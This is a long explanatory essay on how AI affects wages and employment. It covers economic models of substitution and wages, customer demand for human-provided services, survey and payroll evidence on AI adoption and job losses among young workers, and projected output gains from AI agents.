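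Yango considers falling wages implausible, because most estimates of *σ* lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and even the high ones reach only about 1.3. But those estimates measure how well capital in general substitutes for labour, and an agent that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for a person than a lathe or a delivery van is. The formula also holds ordinary capital fixed. If investors respond to better AI by adding buildings and vehicles, workers do better than the formula implies.

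Wages can be high even when machines could produce everything without workers. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives an example in which labour receives a small share of income, but wages are high because machines are imperfect substitutes for people.

Some workers can suffer large losses that don't show up in the average wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) distinguishes workers whom AI can replace, workers who help build AI, and workers such as doctors and teachers, who are in neither group but benefit from using it. Firms start replacing workers in the first group when AI reaches a certain level of productivity and finish when it reaches a higher level.

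In one of their illustrations, the three groups are equally large and AI becomes 73% more productive between those two points. Their formulas imply that output rises by 10%. Replaceable workers' wages fall by 45%, AI builders' wages rise by 65%, and the third group's rise by 10%, in line with output. Replaceable workers' wages then start to recover because these workers can also get jobs building AI, for instance training and checking it. If they couldn't get those jobs, their wages would keep falling.

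Some historical evidence suggests that a lower labour share can accompany higher pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and concludes that more automation would raise average wages in all 12 industrialised countries studied. Their method deserves caution because it uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so the result depends on whether they measure capital in dollars or thousands of dollars. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, they expect wages to fall too.

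### How wages affect the adoption of AI

Lower wages weaken the incentive to automate, as they did for the seven firms. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, the employer saves $170 by using AI when people earn $60 an hour. If wages fall to $20 an hour, a person costs $80 for the task. The AI result costs $30, because the colleague who checks it is paid less too, so the employer saves only $50. An employer that has to spend $500,000 on reorganising the work would then need 10,000 tasks to recover the money, up from about 2,900.

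The wage would have to fall to about $3.30 an hour before the person became cheaper than the AI. If the checker's wage stayed at $60, the person would become cheaper at $17.50. Lower wages therefore protect jobs better when checking the AI requires a specialist whose pay does not also fall.

People can keep a job for a long time because it pays too little to be worth automating. In Restrepo's model, this happens with some supplementary work, because so many people are available to do it that their wages stay below the cost of the compute needed to replace them. They may keep these jobs even though AI could do them, but they cannot expect their pay to rise above that cost.

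In Jackson and Kanik's model, the number of available workers also affects whether firms use AI. In the illustration above, if there were twice as many replaceable workers for each AI builder, AI would have to be 41% more productive before any firm used it. The extra workers would lower wages, so replacing them would save firms less, and scarcer builders would make AI more expensive.

High wages encourage automation. Yango cites research by Acemoglu and Restrepo showing that the countries with the most old people relative to working-age people also have the most robots per worker. A shortage of workers raises wages, which makes robots more worthwhile, though countries with older populations also tend to be richer and better able to afford them.

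If compute keeps getting cheaper, AI will eventually enter paid work, because people would have to accept lower and lower pay to compete with it. Many would stop working before their wage reached $2 an hour, particularly if they had savings or benefits, and the law may not let them work for so little. A minimum wage of $15 an hour does not affect a worker when AI would cost $50 an hour to do the same work, but if that cost falls to $2, the employer will use AI instead.

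## What work would customers still want from a person?

Customers sometimes care whether a person or an AI does the work, though employers often assume they don't. People may go to a café partly for the barista, and parents may want a teacher who knows their child. If enough customers prefer a person and will pay for one, people could keep a good deal of work that AI does more cheaply.

### Companionship as paid work

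Therapists, carers, tutors and hosts all sell attention, so a rule that limited AI to companionship would still let it compete with them. If a family pays a carer to sit with an elderly father for ten hours a week, and he is content to talk to an AI for six of them, the carer could lose six hours' pay.

Many people already use AI for company or emotional support. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. In the UK, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that two in five people aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support, although only one in four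 young people put much trust in theirs.

These surveys count the people who confide in AI but don't measure how much time they spend doing so. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. Many of the people counted may therefore confide in AI only occasionally. The analysis does not cover companion apps, where people talk for much longer.

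It is also unclear how much of the emotional support people get from chatbots replaces paid work. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) describes a survey of 3,800 people in which 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. But people who would never have paid for therapy don't take work from therapists when they talk to a chatbot. AI can even create work for therapists. The journalist Ezra Klein, in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*, recalls that an AI's insight into a personal problem gave him something new to discuss with his therapist.

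The Gallup survey cannot settle this either. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. As Gault notes, lonely people may turn to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both the loneliness and the AI use.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. The participants knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers.

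Most of these users had used AI mainly for productivity rather than company. An AI can therefore displace human contact even when it isn't a companion, because people no longer need to ask a colleague or a friend.

### Can compute replace the human touch?

Restrepo accepts that an AI therapist may lack something a person has, but argues that enough compute can make up for it. He imagines a system that works as well as the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist instead, or would keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch.

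In his model, an AI's lack of a human touch only raises *m*, the compute needed to match an hour of human work. Suppose an AI needs two chip-hours to give advice as good as a therapist's and another eight to be so attentive that the patient no longer minds talking to a machine. Then *m* is ten chip-hours. That might be too expensive to be practical, but *m* is finite and matters less as compute gets cheaper.

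Thompson and colleagues reply that for some goods no amount of compute is enough, so *m* is infinite. People watch sport to see other people struggle and achieve, so a robot that runs faster than any athlete does not give them a better version of it. They add that this may not matter much for growth, because an economy can keep growing without automating athletes.

Chess is a good test, because machines have been better than people at it for decades. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he wondered whether professional tournaments would survive. They did, and in *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind points out that by late 2022 chess was more popular than it had been since 1972. He attributes this partly to achievement, since people enjoy watching others push their limits, and partly to the beauty of a human mind at work.

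Therapy is a harder case, because patients want to get better as well as to have company. Susskind separates understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. He argues that AI has become good at understanding feelings but has made no progress on sharing them. If a dying person wants someone to share their suffering, a machine cannot yet do that, but a patient who wants to sleep better may not mind.

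Customers may also choose a person because the person is cheaper. Suppose a session with a therapist costs $150. If an equally effective AI session costs $10, a patient who still chooses the therapist must value human presence at $140 or more. If the AI session costs $300 because of the compute it uses, the patient may choose the therapist just to save money. Cheaper compute removes that financial reason, but some patients will still prefer a person.

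A clinical trial could show whether patients recover as well with an AI as with a therapist. To test Restrepo's disagreement with Thompson and colleagues, researchers would also have to let patients choose between an AI and a therapist at realistic prices.

### What people say and what they pay

People often say that they prefer human work. In research described by Columbia Business School, participants judged art labeled as AI-made to be less valuable than human-made art. According to Digital Journal, two-thirds of the teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with people. Neither result shows how much people would pay for human work.

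Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of the participants that AI had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. They then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each person would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A randomly chosen price would decide who got the ending, so nobody had a reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

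The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, with the biggest differences in authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But it barely changed what people would pay for the ending. Both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents, and the time they would spend typing differed by about two seconds. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who did not, but offered about as much for the ending.

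This is a reason not to rely on surveys, though the experiment has limits. Participants chose privately, with very little money at stake, and were already halfway through a story they presumably wanted to finish. Someone choosing a novel as a present might care more about who wrote it.

People seem to pay extra for some human-made objects. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that exclusivity made no difference to the price of AI-made prints, so the second figure is uncertain.

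These percentages measure the value of owning the only copy, not the value of human work itself. If human-made and AI-made prints each sold for $10 when many copies existed, an only copy would sell for $14.40 if a person had made it and $12.10 if AI had. The human-made print would therefore sell for about a fifth more. That premium keeps an artist in business if AI prints are slightly cheaper, but not if AI can make a print for a few cents.

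Evidence from services is mixed. Starbucks tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive credited details such as handwritten notes on cups, but also better seats, so the baristas may not deserve all the credit. In Susskind's counterexamples, automated checkouts are replacing friendly cashiers and tax software is replacing the accountant's personal touch, because many customers wanted only their groceries or a finished tax return.

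Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs customers want people to keep. The right study would compare what customers would pay for a fully automated service with what they would pay if a person still did one part of it, such as a doctor who delivers the diagnosis and offers support. If customers would pay enough extra for the human part, a job could survive even if AI did most of its tasks.

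### Could personal work support everyone's wages?

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people keep only because customers want a human, even though machines could do it better and more cheaply. Their examples include priests, judges and lawmakers.

Jobs that customers want a person to do depend on three conditions. Customers must be able to tell a person from a machine, but a robot priest might make small mistakes to pass for human. They must still prefer people when machines have a better record, for instance when an AI judge is less biased than a human one. And they need enough income to pay for human services. Korinek and Juelfs add that if too few of these jobs survive, wages can still fall below what people need to live.

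Consider a town of 100 workers who each earn $100 a day, 30 of them in personal work such as care, teaching and hospitality. AI takes over the other 70 jobs, and all 70 people look for personal work. The town used to spend $3,000 a day on such work and now has to spend $10,000 to keep everyone's pay at $100. If the town's total income, adjusted for prices, grows by a factor of *g*, the new wage is

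wage = $100 × 0.3 × *g*^*ε*,

where *ε* is the income elasticity of spending on personal work. If *ε* is 1.5, a 1% rise in income raises that spending by about 1.5%.

| Income elasticity (*ε*) | Daily wage if the town's income doubles | Daily wage if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $42 | $60 |
| 1 | $60 | $120 |
| 1.5 | $85 | $240 |

Income has to grow 2.2-fold to keep wages from falling when the elasticity *ε* is 1.5, and 11-fold when it is 0.5. The speed at which people lose their other jobs also matters a great deal.

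Imas argues that demand rises strongly with income in what he calls the relational sector, where the person is part of what the customer buys. In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was larger for in-person dining, entertainment and education. He also cites research that credits rising incomes with more than 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services, and changes in relative prices with the rest.

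Imas counts nearly 50 million people already working in relational services in the US, or roughly three in ten workers, a share similar to that in the imaginary town. This count probably overstates the number of jobs customers want a person to do, since schools, hospitals and restaurants also employ clerks and dishwashers whom customers rarely meet.

The economist Phil Trammell objects that comparing today's rich with today's poor is a bad guide to the future. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. He told Patel that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have expected people to buy all the yurts, yogurt and horses they needed and spend the rest on singers. AI could speed up the invention of new machine-made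 goods, which would keep drawing money away from personal work.

However, performers may be a poor guide to personal work in general, because a recording lets one singer entertain millions, while a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. Trammell's point about new goods still applies to nursing. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and expects only that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about developing countries, which have relied on producing commodities for richer ones.

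Patel raises another difficulty. People buy both human services and machine-made goods, but a fully automated factory has no use for a human barista, so money leaks out of the human economy. Suppose the 100 workers in the town spend 40% of their wages on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods, while the owners of the machines spend $3,000 a day on personal services. The workers' total pay settles at

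$3,000/(1 − 0.4) = $5,000,

or $50 each. If the owners spent nothing, the workers could not keep their wages up by serving one another, because 60% of the money would leave at every step. Widespread personal work therefore depends on customers with other income, such as profits, pensions or government benefits.

The supply of people who can do this work and customers' demand for it may both change. Klein fears that young people are losing the skills it requires, since their time with friends fell from about 12 hours a week in 2003 to five in 2024. A shortage of these skills would raise pay for those who have them but would not help a displaced programmer who lacks them. On the demand side, some users already prefer dealing with AI to dealing with people, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*.

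### Theodore's job and Samantha's

In Restrepo's model, compute would go first to bottleneck work, while people might keep much of the supplementary work, which is often personal. The film *Her* depicts nearly the opposite economy, in which Samantha, an AI, provides companionship and Theodore keeps his office job.

Customers' preference for people would not protect Theodore's job. His letters go out in the customer's name, and a computer already fakes the handwriting, so recipients aren't thinking about the man who wrote them. The job fails the first of Korinek and Juelfs's conditions because readers couldn't tell whether Theodore or an AI had written a letter.

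A person might find work keeping others company, but scarce compute would do little to protect their wage. Based on the earlier estimates of how long people use Character.AI, an hour of conversation costs the company a few cents in compute. A person who offered nothing beyond what such an app provides would therefore earn almost nothing. A better AI companion would cost more to run, which would raise the cap on that person's wage.

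Hands-on care, such as bathing a patient or calming a toddler, would require a capable robot as well as an AI that converses well, and the two together could remain more expensive than a human carer for much longer than the AI alone. People could therefore keep the physical side of personal work because they are cheaper, but they would keep the conversation only where customers, unlike Theodore, want a human being enough to pay for one.

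## What has AI done to jobs and pay so far?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and very few report that it has led them to cut jobs. But employment of young people has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### How businesses use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. It rotates through 1.2 million businesses, so each one answers every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Bureau's figures for all US employers as 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026.

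Part of the increase since 2023 came from a change in the question. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 it began asking about any business function. Tabarrok puts the share of businesses using AI at about 10% under the old question and 18% under the new one. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. That seems to have made little difference, since 24.6% of businesses had said yes just before the change.

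Other surveys give much higher figures. TechInformed compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with estimates that 41% of US workers used generative AI for work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Firm size explains some of the gap. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of the firms use AI, but they employ 91% of the workers. But weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share only to 32%. The rest of the gap comes from differences in question wording, in how much respondents know about their firm's use of AI, and perhaps in their wish to seem up to date.

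Businesses can exaggerate their use of AI more easily in survey answers than in payment records. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of the US businesses in the payment records of a company called Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses what firms told the Census Bureau between November 2025 and January 2026, when it also asked how they use AI. It found that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks. At most about a third of them, or about 6% of all US firms, therefore let AI take over any tasks. More than half of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

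Employers are therefore mostly using AI as a tool, though no rule requires them to. Tabarrok reports that when the Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These are probably shares of the firms that use AI, because 5.4% of the answers reported a change two years earlier, when only about 5% of firms used it.

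*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they had put AI into more functions and spent more on integrating it. Whether workers used AI for individual tasks made no significant difference after controlling for those factors. This fits the earlier point about setup costs, since a firm usually has to reorganise the work before AI can replace anyone. But the finding is only a correlation, and firms that were already planning to shrink may have invested more in AI.

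### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of lost jobs concerns people aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could automate each occupation's tasks. Exposure therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not employers use it.

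Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left the exposed occupations 19% behind the others (89 young workers versus 110 for every 100 at the start), up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The effect on total employment is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the exposed occupations, so an 11% fall in that group's employment amounts to at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

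The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell. An employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled saves a wage without dismissing anyone or paying severance, so if AI is replacing workers, one would expect to see it first in hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly ask for help. This is the best evidence that AI played a part in the fall. Higher interest rates could reduce hiring in many office jobs, but there is no obvious reason they would affect the automatable ones most.

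The result is much less certain once education is taken into account. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth, using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison controls for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Range |
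|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

One explanation is that employers cut back on hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI is especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues lean slightly towards the AI explanation because they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, but they do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

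Interest rates explain little of the gap, because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The timing is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allowed for firm-wide changes in employment and found a significant decline only from 2024, so other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Their August revision, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that these firm-level estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

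### Studies that find little or no effect

Exposure studies cannot show whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer people. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could check this for Denmark by linking surveys about AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers.

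One study measured the effects of chatbots using a method called difference-in-differences. If pay rose by 8% among workers who adopted chatbots and by 7% among similar workers who did not, the method would attribute the extra percentage point to the chatbots. The study found differences close to zero in earnings, hours and wages, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release.

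Low use does not explain the lack of an effect. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried them at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. But 85% of all users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, but that firms adopting chatbots were not driving the fall. This finding seriously challenges the view that AI caused the American gap.

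The Danish evidence isn't decisive, because comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss effects that spread between firms. If an accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, the rival may stop hiring. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may also hold off on hiring because it expects to use AI next year. The Danish records also end in December 2024, when employers were using chatbots far more than agents.

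Studies of the whole labour market are even less likely to detect an effect confined to a small group. The Budget Lab at Yale measures how the mix of occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release, reasoning that widespread automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the lab's first analysis, covering 33 months, found a largely stable labour market. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against mass displacement, but such a test could easily miss a loss of 0.6% of jobs.

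Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to study the group most likely to be affected. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, whether they compared it with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

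Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the payroll records. If a graduate cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, there is one fewer young programmer, but the unemployment rate does not rise. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the losses. Some of the young people in those occupations may be earning less than they had hoped, which the unemployment rate also does not measure.

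### Signs of wider losses

Several analyses from autumn 2026 suggest that the losses extend beyond young workers. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the report attributes the decline to employers hiring less rather than to layoffs.

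AI can't easily explain the start of that decline. In September 2023, five months after white-collar employment began to fall, only 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

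Productivity has risen fastest in the industries that use AI most. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), the US information sector, which includes software and telecoms, produced 35% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in late 2022 with 10% fewer employees, so output per job rose by 50%. A Goldman Sachs note of 26 October found that, outside manufacturing, industries that use more AI have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the pattern extends beyond technology to finance and administration.

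But the Financial Times found hardly any such rise in productivity in the UK, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same AI systems. It also dated the American change to 2022, when interest rates rose. If AI were the main cause, it would probably have had more effect elsewhere, though faster adoption by US firms could explain part of the difference.

Goldman's estimate of the recent effect on jobs is also small. Employment in the most exposed US industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and hiring to build data centres and other AI-related construction roughly offset the shortfall.

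### Is AI holding down pay?

Employers may benefit from AI without cutting jobs by giving smaller pay rises. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo reported in July 2026 that wages had grown more slowly in occupations where people use Claude more, while employment in those occupations had not changed. They concluded that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*).

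Small differences in pay growth can add up. If an employee on $80,000 gets rises of 2.5% a year instead of 3.5%, after three years the employer pays about $2,500 a year less. A company with 1,000 such employees saves about $2.5 million a year without dismissing anyone.

Apollo's finding on employment is compatible with what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because a fall in employment among young workers barely changes an occupation's total. The two disagree on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting employment rather than base pay, although base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

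Changes in who employers hire can also distort average pay. Suppose a team has eight senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, so the average is $90,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $94,400 even though nobody got a pay rise. So if employers hire fewer young workers, average pay could hide a slowdown in pay growth.

Apollo's comparison does not show that AI caused the slower growth. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and a weak market for office workers would slow their pay growth whether or not AI caused the weakness. Comparisons between individual workers have the same problem. A survey of 1,005 US workers in June found that those who resisted AI tools earned about 20% less than those who embraced them, but this may be because managers and other well-paid staff are more willing to adopt AI.

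The Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on earnings, but its method could miss a fall in pay across an occupation. If AI lowers the going rate for accountants, firms that use AI and firms that don't can both hire at the lower rate. Comparing the two would then show no difference, even though every accountant earned less. To detect such a fall, researchers would have to compare whole labour markets that adopted AI at different speeds.

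### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

US employers named AI as the reason for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Human Resources Director reports that this was about 21% of all announced cuts, more than for any other reason. But most layoffs never appear in such announcements. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone. At that rate, the cuts attributed to AI would be less than 1% of all layoffs over the nine months.

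Some individual job cuts are large, such as the one at Block that its chief executive attributed to AI. Executives who give this reason may well believe it, but it also sounds better to investors than weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the effect these announcements suggest does not appear in the labour data.

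A more informative test would be whether the company keeps producing as much without the people it dismissed. If it later rehires for the same jobs, it may have overestimated what AI could do, or it may have grown enough to need more staff even though AI does some of the work.

Executives as a group report much less change than these announcements suggest. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

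### Could the layoffs be waiting for a recession?

Goldman Sachs expects a much larger effect over a longer period. In a note of 22 October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of workers. Slower hiring would reduce employment by another 3%. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

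This is a projection, and its main number has changed. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague used the same productivity assumption but estimated that 6% to 7% of workers would be displaced, within a range of 3% to 14%. By June 2026, Briggs's figure was about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade, and he described them as people who would move to new positions, while the October note calls them displaced. Many of them could find other work, so unemployment would not necessarily rise by nine percentage points.

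Briggs also looked at when earlier automation had cost people their jobs. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, was stable while the economy grew, but it fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that past technology had disrupted, each percentage-point rise in national unemployment was associated with an extra 4% fall in employment over five years. If unemployment rose by three points, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose about 12,000 more jobs than in a stable economy.

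Firms have more reason to reorganise during a recession. They have more need to cut costs, the staff who would redesign the work are less busy serving customers, and a mistake puts fewer orders at risk. Four recessions are a small sample, however, and firms may have less reason to wait for one now that they can rent AI by the task instead of buying machines.

The layoffs would be much more visible if they happened over a short period. If employers dismissed 15 million people evenly over ten years, they would add 125,000 layoffs a month to the current 1.6 million, an increase of about 8%. If they dismissed them all during a two-year recession, they would add 625,000 a month, an increase of nearly 40%.

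AI has not caused a wave of layoffs so far. Goldman reported in its mid-November outlook for 2027 that layoffs stayed historically low in 2026 despite fears of AI. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Employers were hiring slowly, and wages were growing by about 3.5% a year. Goldman expects another year like this before AI starts to displace more people.

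Others think a wave of job losses may never come. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to do more checking and supervision as AI takes over the core of a task, much as cranes changed construction work without ending it. The political writer Richard Hanania points out that managers may avoid layoffs because they like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, or don't want to feel like a bad guy.

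Hanania's point weakens the premise that whoever controls the AI gains by putting it to work. A company's owners may gain from replacing a team while the team's manager loses status. If the manager keeps the team, the owners may not notice the extra expense in good years. When profits fall, they have more reason to overrule the manager, which would again concentrate layoffs in recessions.

### Would more capable AI have the same effect?

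Most of these studies measure how employers responded to systems that are out of date. The Danish records stop in 2024, and the Census Bureau last asked about AI's effect on employment in the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI estimates that its agents became much better at long research tasks between March and October 2026. Even the ADP records end in June, before much of that improvement.

Past employment figures may also be a poor guide to future changes, because an employer saves nothing until AI becomes cheaper than a person. In the earlier example of a four-hour task, AI becomes cheaper when it succeeds about 15% of the time. If its success rate rises from 5% to 13%, the employer still has no reason to replace anyone, but a further rise to 20% would make AI the cheaper choice. Employment could therefore stay flat during years of progress and then fall much more quickly. The fall in total employment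 would be more gradual because the threshold differs between firms and tasks.

Even a capable AI system may not reduce the number of jobs. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers when it had about 35 staff, now thinks about ten people with AI could handle much of its analytical work. Casey Mulligan, a former economist at the council, says AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. Both could be right, because when analysis costs less, an office can do the same work with fewer people or take on more of it.

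There may also be a limit to how long firms can keep hiring fewer young people. The economist Claudia Sahm has asked where senior staff will come from if junior jobs disappear. An employer can avoid the problem for a few years by hiring experienced people from other firms, but their supply will shrink if nobody trains beginners. Firms would then have to start hiring juniors again, unless AI could do the senior jobs too by then.

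If AI starts replacing experienced workers, payroll records should show their employment in exposed occupations falling behind, as young workers' employment already has. An even clearer sign would be people in those occupations losing their jobs at a higher rate, especially if the rest of the economy was growing.

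## What would keeping AI out of paid work cost, and what would it protect?

AI has changed employment only slightly so far, so the main cost of keeping it out of paid work would be lost future output. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a study for RAND, estimated that cost by comparing two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. AI only assists people in Tool World, while in Agent World agents can also replace workers and researchers.

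Tool World confines AI only loosely, because people can use it in any job as long as they do the job themselves. A rule that allowed only AI companions would cost more, because employers would lose AI tools too.

### Output with and without agents

Both economies produce output *Y* from capital *K*, technology *A* and labour, and *α* is capital's share of income. In Tool World, all the labour comes from people, *L*:

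*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*).

Agent World also has *N* agents, each of which does the work of *ω* people:

*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × (*L* + *ωN*))^(1 − *α*).

Suppose capital's share is one third and *ω* is 1, so each agent does the work of one person. Adding one agent per worker doubles the labour supply, which multiplies output by 2^(2/3), an increase of about 59%. If each agent did the work of ten people, the top of Sytsma's range, output would be almost five times its original level.

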